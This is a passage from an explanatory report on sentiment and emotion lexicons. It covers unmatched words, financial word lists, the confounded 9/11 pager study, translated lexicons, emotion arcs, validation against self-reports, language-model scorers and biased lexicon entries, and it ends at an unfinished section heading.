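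Language models can also fill gaps. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) used GPT-4o to estimate valence and arousal for phrases, after using about 14,000 human-rated words to choose the best instructions. Such estimates need the same checks against human ratings as any other model's scores.

New slang is a problem even for a specialised lexicon. In *Textual Analysis in Finance* (2021), Loughran and McDonald acknowledge that they did not design their word lists for the slang, symbols and acronyms in tweets about companies. Slang can also give an old word a new meaning. For example, a program using a lexicon that gives *sick* a low valence score would count "that goal was sick" as negative.

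### How unmatched words affect a comparison

Mohammad describes two common ways to treat words missing from the lexicon: count them as neutral, or leave them out of the calculation. Suppose two customer reviews have 100 words each. The words found in the lexicon average +0.4 in both reviews, but there are 40 of them in the first and 20 in the second.

| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
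| Matched words | 40 | 20 |
| Sum of their scores | 40 × 0.4 = 16 | 20 × 0.4 = 8 |
| Average if unmatched words count as neutral | 16 ÷ 100 = 0.16 | 8 ÷ 100 = 0.08 |
| Average if the program ignores unmatched words | 16 ÷ 40 = 0.4 | 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4 |

With the first method, the first review appears twice as positive as the second. This difference is misleading if the second customer was equally pleased but used slang that the lexicon lacks. A study that used this method to compare teenagers with their parents could wrongly conclude that the teenagers are less happy, when the only difference is that they use newer words.

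Ignoring unmatched words removes the false difference, and Mohammad points out that this method does not assume that missing words are neutral. However, using the average to describe the whole review assumes that the missing words would have the same average as the matched ones. Suppose 20 of the unmatched words in the second review are slang insults that would score −0.6 each. The 40 emotional words would then average (8 − 12) ÷ 40, or −0.1. The review would be slightly negative, but the program would still report +0.4.

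Ignoring unmatched words can also hide a real difference. If the other 80 words of the second review are neutral terms such as product codes and dates, its positive words are half as frequent as those in the first, but both averages are still 0.4. The averages also do not show that the second is based on half as many words, so a single wrong entry would change it twice as much.

The right method therefore depends on what the unmatched words are. Researchers can reveal the problem by reporting the share of matched words for each group, here 40% and 20%, and by reading the most frequent unmatched words. If the shares are similar and the unmatched words are mostly neutral, both methods should lead to much the same conclusion.

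### Words with several meanings

A word that is in the lexicon can cause more trouble than one that is missing, because its score may be for a different meaning. Mohammad explains that lexicon entries mostly reflect a word's dominant sense. He considers this a minor problem in general texts because most words have one sense that is much more common than the others. The problem becomes serious in specialised texts, where a different sense may dominate.

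He suggests updating or removing the affected entries and, for some purposes, dropping highly ambiguous words altogether. For example, *harry* has a negative meaning as a verb, so it should not count in texts about a person called Harry. Dropping ambiguous words removes some wrong scores but leaves more words without a score. Researchers who plan to analyse many texts from one field can instead have people rate its vocabulary in the senses used there.

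### Financial reports

Finance researchers had often measured the tone of annual reports with the Harvard list of negative words. This general word list is part of the General Inquirer, the dictionary that Mohammad and Turney also drew on. Loughran and McDonald tested the list on 50,115 annual reports, about 2.5 billion words, that 8,341 US companies filed between 1994 and 2008.

Almost three-quarters (73.8%) of the negative words that the Harvard list found in the reports were not typically negative in finance. They included *tax*, *costs*, *capital*, *liability*, *board* and *vice*, which usually came from "vice president". Six of these words (*tax*, *costs*, *capital*, *cost*, *expense* and *expenses*) made up more than a fifth of the negative count.

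Words such as *tax* appear in almost every report and mainly make the measure less precise, but words specific to one industry can bias it. *Mine* was the most common "negative" word in the reports of coal and precious-metal companies, and it made up over 25% of the negative words in Coeur d'Alene Mines' 1999 report. *Cancer* was the tenth most common in drug companies' reports. A researcher who used this list to compare industries could mistake a company's line of business for pessimism.

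To build a replacement, Loughran and McDonald examined every word that appeared in at least 5% of the reports and judged how companies most often used it. Their list has 2,337 negative words, about half of which are also on the expanded Harvard list. It includes *felony*, *litigation* and *misstatement*, which the Harvard list lacks.

They then tested both lists against share prices, on the assumption that investors react worse to more negative reports. For each report, they subtracted the whole market's return from the company's share return over the four days from the filing date. They sorted the reports into five groups by their proportion of negative words. Returns fell steadily from the least to the most negative group with the finance list, but followed no consistent pattern with the Harvard list. After they controlled for company size, industry and other factors, only the finance list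 had a statistically significant link with returns.

A different way of counting removed most of the Harvard list's disadvantage. Loughran and McDonald reduced the effect of repetition within a report, so that ten uses of a word counted about 3.3 times as much as one. They also multiplied each word's weight by

**log(number of reports ÷ number of reports that contain the word)**

This factor is about 0.1 for a word found in 90% of reports and about 8.5 for a word found in only ten of them. With this weighting, words such as *tax* counted for very little, and the two lists had almost the same relationship with returns. The weighting may reduce the influence of *mine* less, because few companies outside one industry use the word, so it does not count as common.

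The study is good evidence that a general list can misread specialised texts, but weaker evidence that the new list measures tone well. Loughran and McDonald decided which words were negative in finance, so the 73.8% figure depends on their judgement. Share returns are an indirect test of tone, and even with all the control variables, the statistical models explained less than 3% of the variation in returns. *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis (Digest Summary)* (Larocco, 2015) reports that a later analysis of more than 77,000 annual reports found Diction, another general tool, unsuitable as well.

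### Pager messages from 11 September 2001

In 2010 the psychologists Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff published a study of how Americans' emotions changed on the day of the 11 September attacks. They used text messages that WikiLeaks had put online, which had been sent to more than 85,000 pagers. Mainz University's *Sadness, fear, anger* (2010) puts the collection at 573,000 records and 6.4 million words. Back's team used LIWC to count words for sadness, anxiety and anger through the day.

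Anger words appeared to rise steadily and were almost ten times as frequent at the end of the day as at the beginning. Sadness and anxiety did not rise comparably. The university suggested that the result helped explain the discrimination and confrontational politics that followed the attacks.

The psychologist Cynthia Pury downloaded the same data to look for signs of courage. When she opened the messages in a spreadsheet, she soon noticed one that recurred thousands of times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought*. The message asked someone to reboot a named computer and contained the word "CRITICAL", which LIWC counts as an anger word but which here meant "urgent".

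Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, reports that nearly identical reboot messages to a single pager contained 5,974 of the 16,624 anger words, or 35.9%. The first arrived at 11:42 a.m., and by 3:30 p.m. they had levelled off at about 46 every five minutes. Other traffic declined from the afternoon onwards, so the reboot messages' share of total traffic grew, reaching about 17% by the end. The apparent rise in anger therefore continued for hours after the rate of reboot messages had stopped rising.

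The correlation between the time of day and the number of anger words per message was 0.84 with these messages included and 0.20 without them. People used more anger words after the first attack, about 0.039 per message compared with 0.019 before, but from then on the remaining data showed no clear upward trend (a correlation of 0.08).

Because the data contained many technical codes, Back's team counted only words that LIWC recognised. This excluded the codes but not ordinary words in automatic messages, such as *critical*. Back, Küfner and Egloff (2011) replied to the criticism in *Automatic or the people?* Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed* quotes their acknowledgement that the reboot messages had distorted the results for anger, but not for sadness or anxiety.

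The size of the collection did not prevent this mistake. Random errors tend to cancel out over millions of words, but the reboot messages all shifted the anger score in the same direction and became more prominent as the day went on.

### Lexicons in translation

For many languages, the only large emotion lexicon is a translation of an English one. In the NRC's machine translations, each translated word keeps the score that English speakers gave the original. Mohammad warns that the translations contain errors, more for some language pairs than others, and that emotional associations may differ between cultures.

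Öhman (2021), in *SELF & FEIL*, checked the Finnish translation of the NRC Emotion Lexicon entry by entry. The corrected version has 12,448 entries, 12.2% fewer than the original. About 83% of the corrections dealt with duplicates, which arose because Google Translate tends to choose a word's most common translation when the word is given without context. It translated *pious*, *devout*, *saintly* and *godly* all as *hurskas*, so the Finnish list lost three words that Finnish speakers might use. Öhman replaced some duplicates with closer translations and deleted others.

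Some of the remaining corrections were needed because a word had been translated in the wrong sense. The English raters had given *birch* negative associations, probably because they were thinking of flogging with a birch rod, but the Finnish entry was *koivu*, the tree. Other translations were too mild, such as the Finnish word given for *rabble*, which meant only a herd or flock.

Cultural differences accounted for 0.9% of the corrections, mostly to religious words that seemed too positive for Finland. This figure probably understates how often associations differ. Because one person made most of the corrections, Öhman left doubtful associations unchanged unless they were glaringly wrong, to keep that person's opinions from shaping the lexicon.

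Öhman tested the result by applying both versions to the Finnish novel *Rautatie* ("The Railroad"), and an expert in Finnish literature compared the emotional courses they produced. The overall patterns were similar, but the expert found the corrected version more accurate in detail. This is only modest evidence, because the test involved one novel and one expert. The test also revealed a gap that better translation could not have fixed. The corrected lexicon matched 584 trust words in the book, compared with 321 for the original, and the most common was *rautatie* itself, so the book's subject had probably raised its trust score.

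Translated lexicons pose a problem for comparisons between countries. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) used the English VAD lexicon for Twitter posts and its Chinese translation for posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Giving a word and its translation the same score avoids the difficulty of comparing two lexicons with different raters and scales. However, this method cannot detect when a word is more pleasant to people in one country than in the other. It can show only whether people used words with certain English scores more or less often.

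This matters less if associations are mostly stable across languages, and there is good evidence that they are. Besides the studies that Mohammad cites, Buechel and colleagues point to two earlier comparisons of many lexicons, which found that translated words largely keep their emotional values. Their method relies on this stability. They translated an English lexicon, copied its scores, and trained a model to predict those scores from word embeddings in the other language. The model then scored many more words and rescored the translated ones, which could correct some errors. The resulting lexicons have more than 100,000 entries per language.

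Buechel and colleagues compared these scores with 26 sets of human ratings in 12 languages. The scores agreed with the human ratings about as well as those from the best single-language methods, and for some languages and emotions this agreement exceeded the reliability of the human ratings. But the 12 languages were mostly European, and none was African. For most of the 91 languages, the researchers had no human ratings and could only compare their predictions with translated English scores. That comparison would not reveal where a word's emotional associations differ from those of its English translation.

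Stability is also an average over thousands of words, so the overall correlation can be high even when there are large differences on particular topics, as religious words in Finnish suggest. A translated lexicon is therefore a reasonable starting point for studying broad trends within one language, but poor evidence that two cultures feel differently about religion.

### Less-resourced languages

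Using a language model instead of a lexicon does not remove the gap between languages. BRIGHTER, the collection of emotion data in 28 languages, contains nearly 100,000 texts that fluent speakers labelled for perceived emotion. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *BRIGHTER*, tested five language models on it, with eight labelled examples in each prompt. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 11*, report on a competition that used these data and a few further languages, in which teams could also train their systems on labelled texts. (Mohammad is a co-author of both papers.)

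| Language | Texts | Best of five language models | Best competition system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Written for the dataset | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| English | Social media | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Hausa | News and social media | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | News and social media | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Yoruba | News | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Emakhuwa | Translated from the Mozambican Portuguese texts | 0.20 | 0.33 |

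These macro-F1 scores are not directly comparable across languages, because the texts and annotators differ. For example, most of the Hindi texts have only one emotion label, which makes the task easier. English texts had at least five annotators each, while Yoruba texts had three.

Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, allows a fairer comparison. Its texts are checked translations of the Mozambican Portuguese ones, and the two datasets have the same reliability scores, so the emotion labels were apparently carried over too. Even so, the best competition system scored 0.55 in Portuguese and 0.33 in Emakhuwa. Some emotion may have been lost in translation, but much of the gap is probably because the models had learned from so little Emakhuwa text.

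More labelled examples alone may not close such gaps. The competition offered more training texts in Yoruba (2,992) than in English (2,768), yet the best Yoruba score was far lower. A model's previous exposure to a language seems to matter more. Muhammad and colleagues note that one of the smaller models they tested did poorly in Igbo, Emakhuwa and Yoruba, none of which was in its original training text. By contrast, in *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 11*, Sani, Abubakar and colleagues (2025) started from a model already trained on African languages and report an F1 score of 0.735 for Hausa on validation data, close to the winning score of 0.751 on the test data.

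The models in these studies date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do considerably better. Models usually scored higher with instructions in English than in the language of the text, especially for less-resourced languages. A developer who writes instructions in Hausa for Hausa texts could therefore underestimate what a model can do.

Muhammad and colleagues criticise an earlier multilingual dataset for relying on translation, which they say may miss cultural nuances. Their own collection also includes some translated texts, such as a French novel translated into Algerian Arabic, because suitable material was scarce. It covers 28 languages, while Africa and Asia alone have more than 4,000, and they state that it does not fully represent how people use those 28.

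### Checking a lexicon against the texts

Mohammad's tip to look up the most frequent words and delete unsuitable entries takes little time to follow, because a few words usually account for most of the matches. In the financial reports, 30 words made up 59% of the Harvard negative count, although the expanded list had 4,187 entries. The financial and pager cases suggest the following procedure:

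1. **List the matched words by frequency, separately for each group or period.** *Mine* was not among the 30 most common negative words across all the financial reports, so a single overall list would not have drawn attention to it.
2. **Read a sample of passages for each frequent word.** A few lines are enough to show that *vice* belongs to "vice president" or that *Harry* is a person.
3. **Look for repeated and automated text.** A large number of matches from one sender, or many nearly identical messages, is a warning sign. *Emotions in pagers after 9/11*, a teaching page on the pager study, adds that automated accounts cause the same problem on social media.
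4. **Remove or correct the cause of the error.** If a word has the wrong meaning throughout the texts, the user can delete its entry or give it a new score. If repetition is the problem, it is better to delete the repeated messages. Pury did this, so *critical* still counted where people had used it to express disapproval.
5. **List the most frequent unmatched words and report the share of words matched.** The first four steps cannot reveal words that the lexicon lacks. The user can add important ones, preferably with ratings from people who know how the group in question uses them.

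A fluent speaker of the target language has to check a translated lexicon, since a user who knows only the English words would not notice that the Finnish word *koivu* means a birch tree.

This procedure gives researchers more control over their results, which can be a disadvantage. Loughran and McDonald see it as a strength of the Harvard list that researchers cannot choose which words are negative. Someone who expects anger to rise could, even unintentionally, delete mainly the entries that contradict that expectation. To limit this risk, researchers can decide on changes before they compare groups, publish the list of changes, and report the results with and without them.

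## Scoring texts and drawing conclusions from the scores

Even a lexicon that suits the texts gives scores only for individual words. Researchers have to combine these into a score for a text, a month or a city, and then decide what a difference between two scores shows.

### Two measures and the effect of neutral words

Mohammad gives two basic measures. For a lexicon that lists words by category, researchers can count how often a category occurs:

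**percentage of anger words = 100 × number of anger words ÷ number of words in the text**

For a lexicon with real-valued scores, they can average the scores of the words they find:

**mean valence = sum of the matched words' scores ÷ number of matched words**

The percentage of anger words can rise while their average intensity falls, for example if customers stop writing *furious* and write *annoyed* twice as often. Mean valence is close to zero both in a technical manual and in a set of reviews that are half praise and half complaint. Researchers can tell these apart by averaging the positive and negative words separately, as Mohammad mentions in his 2020 paper. He considers percentages less open to misreading because readers know what the researcher counted. Many ready-made tools return a "sentiment score" without adequately explaining what it means.

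Many matched words have scores close to zero, and some researchers drop them before averaging, which makes differences between groups or periods look larger. Suppose that customer reviews from May and June each contain 100 matched words, 70 of them neutral, with a score of 0. In May, 20 words score +0.6 and 10 score −0.6. In June, 15 score +0.6 and 15 score −0.6. May's average is 0.06 higher than June's if the neutral words are included, and 0.2 higher if they are dropped.

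| Words included | May | June | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.046 |
| Only the 30 emotional words | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.151 |

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, calculated here as if each word were an independent observation. Dropping the neutral words more than triples both the difference and the standard error. In both rows the difference is about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. A chart of the second row would look more dramatic, although both rows use the same emotional words.

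Dropping words that are only weakly associated with an emotion can make a measure more accurate. Mohammad suspects that such entries contain more rating errors. Teodorescu and Mohammad (2022), in *Frustratingly Easy Sentiment Analysis of Text Streams*, tried a range of cut-offs on human-labelled texts. For valence, keeping every word usually worked best. For anger, joy and sadness, the best results came from keeping only words with scores above roughly 0.66 to 0.75, and for fear, only those above 0.25. They chose and evaluated these cut-offs on the same texts, so other researchers should test their own instead of copying them.

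### What a change in word use shows

Suppose anger words in posts about a rail company rise from 5 to 6 in every 1,000 words. Mohammad advises researchers to write that "the use of anger words grew by 20%", not that "anger grew by 20%". He accepts that a marked increase in anger words probably indicates more anger, but sees no evidence that anger grew by 20%.

The second claim would require anger to rise in exact proportion to anger words, which could fail to happen in many ways. For example, passengers may be as angry as before but more willing to say so, or a few very angry passengers may have started to post every day. Anger also has no agreed unit, so it is unclear what a 20% increase would mean.

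Percentages are even more misleading for mean valence, because the zero point of the scale is a convention. If the mean rises from 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, it has doubled, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the same change is from 0.51 to 0.52, an increase of 2%. Reporting the change in points and comparing it with the usual month-to-month variation is safer.

Mohammad also recommends comparing scores rather than reporting them in isolation. Readers can learn little from being told that a company's customers use five anger words in every 100, but they can interpret a rise since last year or a difference between two companies.

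Careful wording does not prevent every mistake. The psychologists who studied the pager messages of 11 September could have written that the use of LIWC's anger words rose almost tenfold during the day. This would have been true of their data, but most readers would still have concluded that people were growing angrier. The wording rule limits claims about the size of a change, but researchers need to check the texts to confirm its direction.

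### Why averages can be sound when single scores are not

Mohammad recommends lexicons for broad trends, not for single texts. A simple model shows when he is right:

**score of a text = true value + bias + noise**

The true value is whatever the researcher wants to measure, such as the valence that readers would perceive. Bias is an error that all the texts share, for example because the lexicon gives *tax* a negative score and every company report mentions tax. Noise is an error that varies at random from text to text, such as when the program misses a joke in one post and a "not" in the next.

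Suppose that valence runs from −1 to 1 and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The score of a single text would typically be wrong by about half a point, which is enough to make a mildly positive post look negative. When researchers average *n* texts, errors in opposite directions partly cancel:

**standard error of the mean = 0.5 ÷ √n**

The standard error is 0.05 for 100 texts and 0.025 for 400, so it takes four times as many texts to halve it. A bias of −0.1 does not shrink with more texts. With a million texts the standard error would be only 0.0005, but the estimate would still be about 0.1 too low.

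Bias is less of a problem when researchers compare scores. If it lowers the scores by 0.1 in both May and June, it doesn't affect the difference between the months. But a bias that changes over time does distort comparisons, as it did when automatic messages made up a growing share of the pager traffic.

The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. Four hundred copies of one message contain the same error 400 times, so averaging them is no better than scoring the message once. Four hundred posts by one person with unusual writing habits have the same problem to a lesser degree.

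### The emotion-arc experiments

An emotion arc is a series of average emotion scores over time, such as the mean valence of each day's posts about a product. To find out how accurate such arcs are, Teodorescu and Mohammad (2023), in *Evaluating Emotion Arcs Across Languages*, used 18 datasets in nine languages. These included tweets, text messages and film reviews, and people had labelled every text for valence. The main experiment had four steps:

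1. Put the texts in order, from the lowest human label to the highest.
2. Average the human labels of the first 100 texts, move forward by one text, average again, and continue to the end. The result is the "gold" arc, which serves as the correct answer.
3. Build a second arc from the same texts with lexicon scores in place of human labels.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two arcs, which is 1 if they always rise and fall together.

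They repeated this for windows of 1 to 300 texts, and up to 500 for some languages. For languages other than English, they used automatic translations of an English lexicon. The 2022 version of the study also covered four emotion categories.

| What the arc measured | Correlation for single texts | Correlation for averages |
|---|---|---|
| Valence in English tweets | About 0.5 to 0.6 | High 0.90s from 100 texts |
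| Valence in Arabic and Spanish tweets | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.98 to 0.99 from 200 texts |
| Valence in tweets in six African languages | Mostly 0.1 to 0.2 | Mid-0.90s from 200 texts |
| Anger, fear, joy and sadness in tweets in English, Arabic and Spanish | About 0.1 to 0.3 | Mid-0.80s to high 0.90s from 200 texts |

A method that scores single tweets poorly can still follow a trend closely. Mohammad's advice to average at least 100 texts comes from experiments in which the number of texts mattered more than any other choice. With windows of 100 texts or more, it made little difference to valence arcs whether the program counted words missing from the lexicon as neutral or ignored them.

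Real series will often be harder to follow. Teodorescu and Mohammad sorted the texts by their labels, so the gold arc climbed steadily from the most negative texts to the most positive. When they tested more erratic streams with 200 peaks and 200 troughs, the correlations were consistently lower, though still above 0.9 with 100 texts per window.

How many texts are enough depends on how much the true average moves. In the simple model, if there is no bias and the true monthly averages have a standard deviation of *s*, then:

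**correlation with the true averages = s ÷ √(s² + standard error²)**

With 100 texts a month and noise of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05. The correlation is 0.97 if *s* is 0.2, but only 0.71 if *s* is 0.05. With 400 texts a month, the second correlation would rise to 0.89. A hundred texts a month may therefore be enough to track the reaction to a product recall but too few to detect a slow drift in opinion.

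In another part of the study, Teodorescu and Mohammad simulated a system that gave 60% of tweets the right label out of seven and a random wrong label to the rest. With a few hundred tweets per window, its arcs were almost perfect. Because the errors were random, this result shows only that noise averages out. The simulation leaves out shared bias, which a real system would have if it regularly mistook sarcasm for praise.

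The gold arcs were averages of labels from annotators, not from the people who wrote the texts. The experiments therefore show that lexicons can reproduce trends in perceived emotion. Teodorescu and Mohammad acknowledge this by warning readers not to read their work as detecting how people feel. Yet their abstract describes arcs as capturing how a person or population "feels over time", and Mohammad's 2023 paper cites the study as evidence that lexicons can accurately determine broad trends in "the emotional state of a population". That claim goes further than the experiments support, and Mohammad's own wording rule discourages such claims.

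The results also may not extend to novels. Teodorescu and Mohammad doubt that the average of a story's sentences captures its emotional course, and nobody has a good way to collect the correct course from readers. *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) used windows of 10,000 words for its arcs of books and treated that length as the minimum for a meaningful score. 100 tweets contain far less text.

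### Tests against self-reports

Studies comparing word counts with people's own reports have had very different results, depending on whether they follow individuals, compare places or track a whole population over time.

Emotion word counts are mostly poor measures of how individuals feel. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...?*, combined four studies in which young adults reported their feelings several times a day and shared their Facebook posts. The emotion words in people's posts did not predict how they felt, or vice versa. Human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were did predict the writers' feelings, so the posts contained relevant information that word counting missed.

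When Kross and colleagues also simulated much larger amounts of data, significant relationships appeared, but in three of six statistical models they were in the wrong direction. This is expected if the counts contain bias as well as noise, because more data can make a biased relationship statistically significant without removing the bias.

Speech gave no better results. *The Language of Well-Being* (Sun, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) analysed recordings from 185 students who wore an audio recorder for a week and reported their emotions four times a day. Across 1,579 observations, LIWC's emotion scores were not significantly associated with the students' reports.

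Word counts can work when people write about a strong emotion. *Measuring Emotional Expression with the Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count* (2007) describes experiments in which people recalled sad or amusing events or reacted to film clips of either kind. LIWC's counts differed between the two conditions in the expected ways. But these experiments compared groups that the researchers had deliberately made different, and people's ordinary posts and conversations are often about something other than their feelings.

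Some researchers apply the 100-text advice to one person's posts. *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024) does this to study mental health, and cites the arc experiments in support. A habit such as ending every message with "lol" affects all of a person's scores alike, so it would largely cancel out in that person's own trend, but it would still distort a comparison with someone who never writes "lol".

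Comparisons between places can go wrong in the same way. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared more than a billion tweets with 1.73 million survey responses from 1,208 US counties. Counties that used more of LIWC's positive words reported *lower* life satisfaction (a correlation of −0.21). The result for LabMT, a list of happiness ratings for about 10,000 common words, was similar (−0.27). Counties that used more of LIWC's negative words also reported lower life satisfaction, as expected.

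Three words, *lol*, *love* and *good*, accounted for about a quarter of LIWC's positive matches, and all three were more common in poorer and less happy counties. People also use *lol* to flirt, to be ironic or to soften a remark. When Jaidka and colleagues removed the three words, LIWC's correlation with happiness changed from −0.13 to 0.13, which is still weak. They used the survey results to identify the misleading words, so a researcher without a survey could not have made the same correction with confidence.

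Differences between Twitter users and survey respondents did not explain the reversal. It remained when Jaidka and colleagues adjusted both samples to match each county's population by age, gender, education and income, and when they compared counties only with others in the same state.

Models trained on labelled data were more successful, and one trained on county surveys reached a correlation of up to 0.64. The World Happiness Report (2023) gives a similar correlation of 0.62 for estimates tested against the same polling company's surveys. Against a government survey, the correlation for life satisfaction estimates rose from 0.37 to 0.54 over a decade, whereas the correlation for income was 0.35.

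However, a good estimate of a county's well-being may have little to do with emotion. In the study by Jaidka and colleagues, *taxes* and *mortgages* signalled higher well-being, presumably because people with good incomes and their own homes mention them more. Such a model partly measures prosperity, so if interest rates rose sharply and worried homeowners began to tweet about their mortgages, its estimate of their well-being might rise. Even the trained models were weak for individuals. Among 2,321 Facebook users, the models' correlations with self-reports were below 0.25, and the correlation for LIWC's positive words was 0.04.

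Text scores have agreed better with surveys when tracking population trends over time. In 2021, David Garcia, Max Pellert and colleagues published a comparison of emotional expression on Twitter in the United Kingdom with a weekly representative survey. They set out their predictions in advance, adjusted for the gender balance of Twitter users, and found a substantial correlation. In 2022 they reported strong correlations between the daily mood of an Austrian newspaper's readers and the tone of discussions on its website. That survey lasted only about three weeks. The best results came from combining a word list with a trained model, so they are not evidence for word counting alone.

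### Why the results differ

The simple model explains much of the disagreement. When researchers follow one country from week to week, most of the people and their writing habits stay the same. A word such as *lol* therefore distorts every week's score by a similar amount, and the distortion largely cancels out when the weeks are compared. But writing habits differ between counties along with income and culture, so the distortion varies with what the researchers want to measure and can reverse the result, no matter how many tweets they collect.

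Larger emotional changes are also easier to detect. A lockdown or a terrorist attack affects the mood of many people at once, so the true average moves more relative to the noise. Garcia, Pellert and colleagues found that their method worked best when mood varied strongly. By contrast, a student's mood may differ little from one ordinary day to the next, and a recording of a few conversations contains few emotion words.

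Population scores might also follow public mood even if they don't show how each writer feels. In the British study, many emotional tweets referred to other people. The World Happiness Report (2022) notes that people regularly share their emotions and so influence how others feel. The tweet "everyone at work is worried" is evidence about the writer's colleagues, even if the writer is calm. Scoring that tweet as worried would be an error in a study of individuals but could improve an estimate for the whole country.

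The arc experiments avoided most of these difficulties because they compared the lexicon's scores with annotators' labels for the same texts. If an unhappy person used cheerful words in a post, the annotators probably labelled it as positive, and the lexicon's positive score counted as correct. Scores that correlate at 0.98 with annotators' labels could therefore still have a correlation near zero with the writers' feelings.

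Researchers can treat a trend in lexicon scores as reasonable evidence about perceived emotion if they have checked the texts and averaged the scores of enough of them. To make a claim about felt emotion, they also need self-reports at the same level as the claim, whether that is a country, a city or a person. A survey that confirms a national trend does not validate a ranking of cities, and confirming both would not validate a score for one person.

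### Lexicons and language models as text scorers

Language models are much better than word lists at scoring single texts, as the companion agent results described earlier illustrate. The advantage shrinks when researchers average many texts. Teodorescu and Mohammad found that neural networks from 2013 to 2019 already produced arcs with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 from only ten tweets per window. With 300 tweets per window, both the neural network arcs and the lexicon arcs were nearly perfect. A language model is therefore most useful for small samples, or when a lexicon's bias is likely to differ between the groups being compared.

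Language models have biases of their own. In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) studied how seven small models chose among six emotions for 9,870 texts whose writers had reported their own feelings. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many features, each active for only some inputs. Features for disgust were generally weak and tended to be active together with those for anger, which could explain why models often mistake disgust for anger. If a food scandal disgusted customers, such a model might label many of their posts as angry, and averaging more posts would not correct the error.

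The same research shows that a model can be partly inspected. For each emotion, an average of about three features per layer had much of the influence on the answer. In one model, switching off the relevant features in the last layers changed about 80% of the answers that had been correct. This analysis requires specialist skills and access to the model's internal values, which companies do not provide for most commercial models. With a lexicon, anyone can list the words behind a score in a few minutes, as Pury's discovery of the reboot messages illustrates. A language model can explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that answer.

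Lexicons are also cheaper than language models, although the difference matters mainly for large projects. A laptop can look up the words of a million posts at almost no cost. A language model that processed 40 tokens of text and 100 tokens of instructions for each post would process 140 million tokens in total, which would cost $140 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, before counting the model's answers. Many research groups could afford that once, but the cost would matter to a service that scored hundreds of millions of posts every day. Lexicons also take work, since someone has to check their entries against the texts.

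A fixed lexicon and program always give the same text the same score, but a language model's answer can change with the wording of the instructions, the settings or the version. Researchers can avoid much of this variation by downloading a model and keeping that copy. They should also score a whole time series with one version, because a difference in bias between models may look like a change in public mood.

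The advice about removing neutral words and handling unmatched ones applies only to lexicons. The wording rule also applies to language models with a small change, and a researcher would write that "the model labelled 20% more posts as angry". Comparisons and large samples still matter because a language model's scores also contain bias and noise, even if both are smaller.

With either method, researchers can estimate the bias directly by having annotators label a random sample of texts from each group or period. If individual scores differ randomly from the labels by 0.5, a sample of 200 texts gives the average error to within about 0.035, so a 0.2 difference in bias between groups would be easy to see. Detecting a gap between what the texts express and what their writers felt would require self-reports instead of annotators' labels.

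## Unequal treatment of social groups

A method can have little bias overall and still make large errors for some groups of people. Three separate faults can cause this.

| Fault | Example | How to look for it | Personal data needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased lexicon entries | A lexicon links *lesbian* to disgust | Read the entries for words that name groups | No |
| Unequal scores for matching sentences | "My daughter feels devastated" scores higher for sadness than "My son feels devastated" | Change only the group in a sentence and compare the scores | No |
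| Unequal accuracy | A system misses more of the anger in one group's posts | Compare error rates on posts by members of each group | Yes |

A system can have one of these faults without the others. For example, a classifier might give identical scores to sentences about daughters and sons but still misread posts written in a regional dialect.

### Biased entries in the NRC Emotion Lexicon

Zad, Jimenez and Finlayson (2021), in *Hell Hath No Fury?*, found that the NRC Emotion Lexicon linked *lesbian* and *fat* to disgust and sadness, *mosque* to anger, and *blackness* to fear and sadness. A researcher who used the lexicon to study news about mosques could find anger in the coverage even if it was neutral in tone.

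Many of the faults that Zad and colleagues found had nothing to do with social groups. For example, the lexicon links *console* to sadness, which may suit the verb but not the noun for a piece of furniture. They estimated that biases and simple errors together affected a few hundred entries, roughly 5%, but did not count the biased entries separately.

They corrected the lexicon in three steps:

1. They took the 4,463 words that had at least one emotion label and made a separate entry for each part of speech, which gave 6,166 entries.
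2. A program looked for evidence that each entry was emotional, using dictionary definitions and the WordNet Affect Lexicon. It found such evidence for 2,328 entries.
3. Two of the researchers checked every entry by hand. They marked 2,480 as neutral and left 3,686 with at least one emotion.

When an existing program used the corrected lexicon to label sentences from fairy tales, its F1 score rose from 0.435 to 0.484. The corrections therefore improved accuracy, but the test did not measure fairness, and words such as *lesbian* and *mosque* are probably rare in classic fairy tales.

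Zad and colleagues treat the link between *lesbian* and disgust as a fault in the lexicon. But if an entry records how raters perceived a word, it may accurately reflect their prejudice. Zad and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that asking how much a word is associated with an emotion may have led people to search for any possible link. If so, the entry is evidence of a badly worded question and only weak evidence of prejudice.

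Whether to keep such entries depends on the lexicon's purpose, although Mohammad admits that it can be hard to tell which biases are inappropriate. A lexicon's maker can keep the original ratings for research on prejudice and publish a cleaned version, with a list of the changes, for other uses.

Only about five people rated each word sense in the NRC Emotion Lexicon, so a biased entry may reflect the answers of two or three online workers. This weakens the case for keeping biased entries to study prejudice, since such a study would need many more raters and information about who they were.

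Removing entries from a lexicon does not affect a model that has already learned the same association from other texts, and users may never receive the corrected version. ELRA, the European Language Resources Association, lists the corrected lexicon separately, with 5,916 entries. The official home page, *NRC Emotion Lexicon* (Mohammad and Turney, 2011), still lists the version as 0.92, released in July 2011.

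### Sentences that differ only in the group

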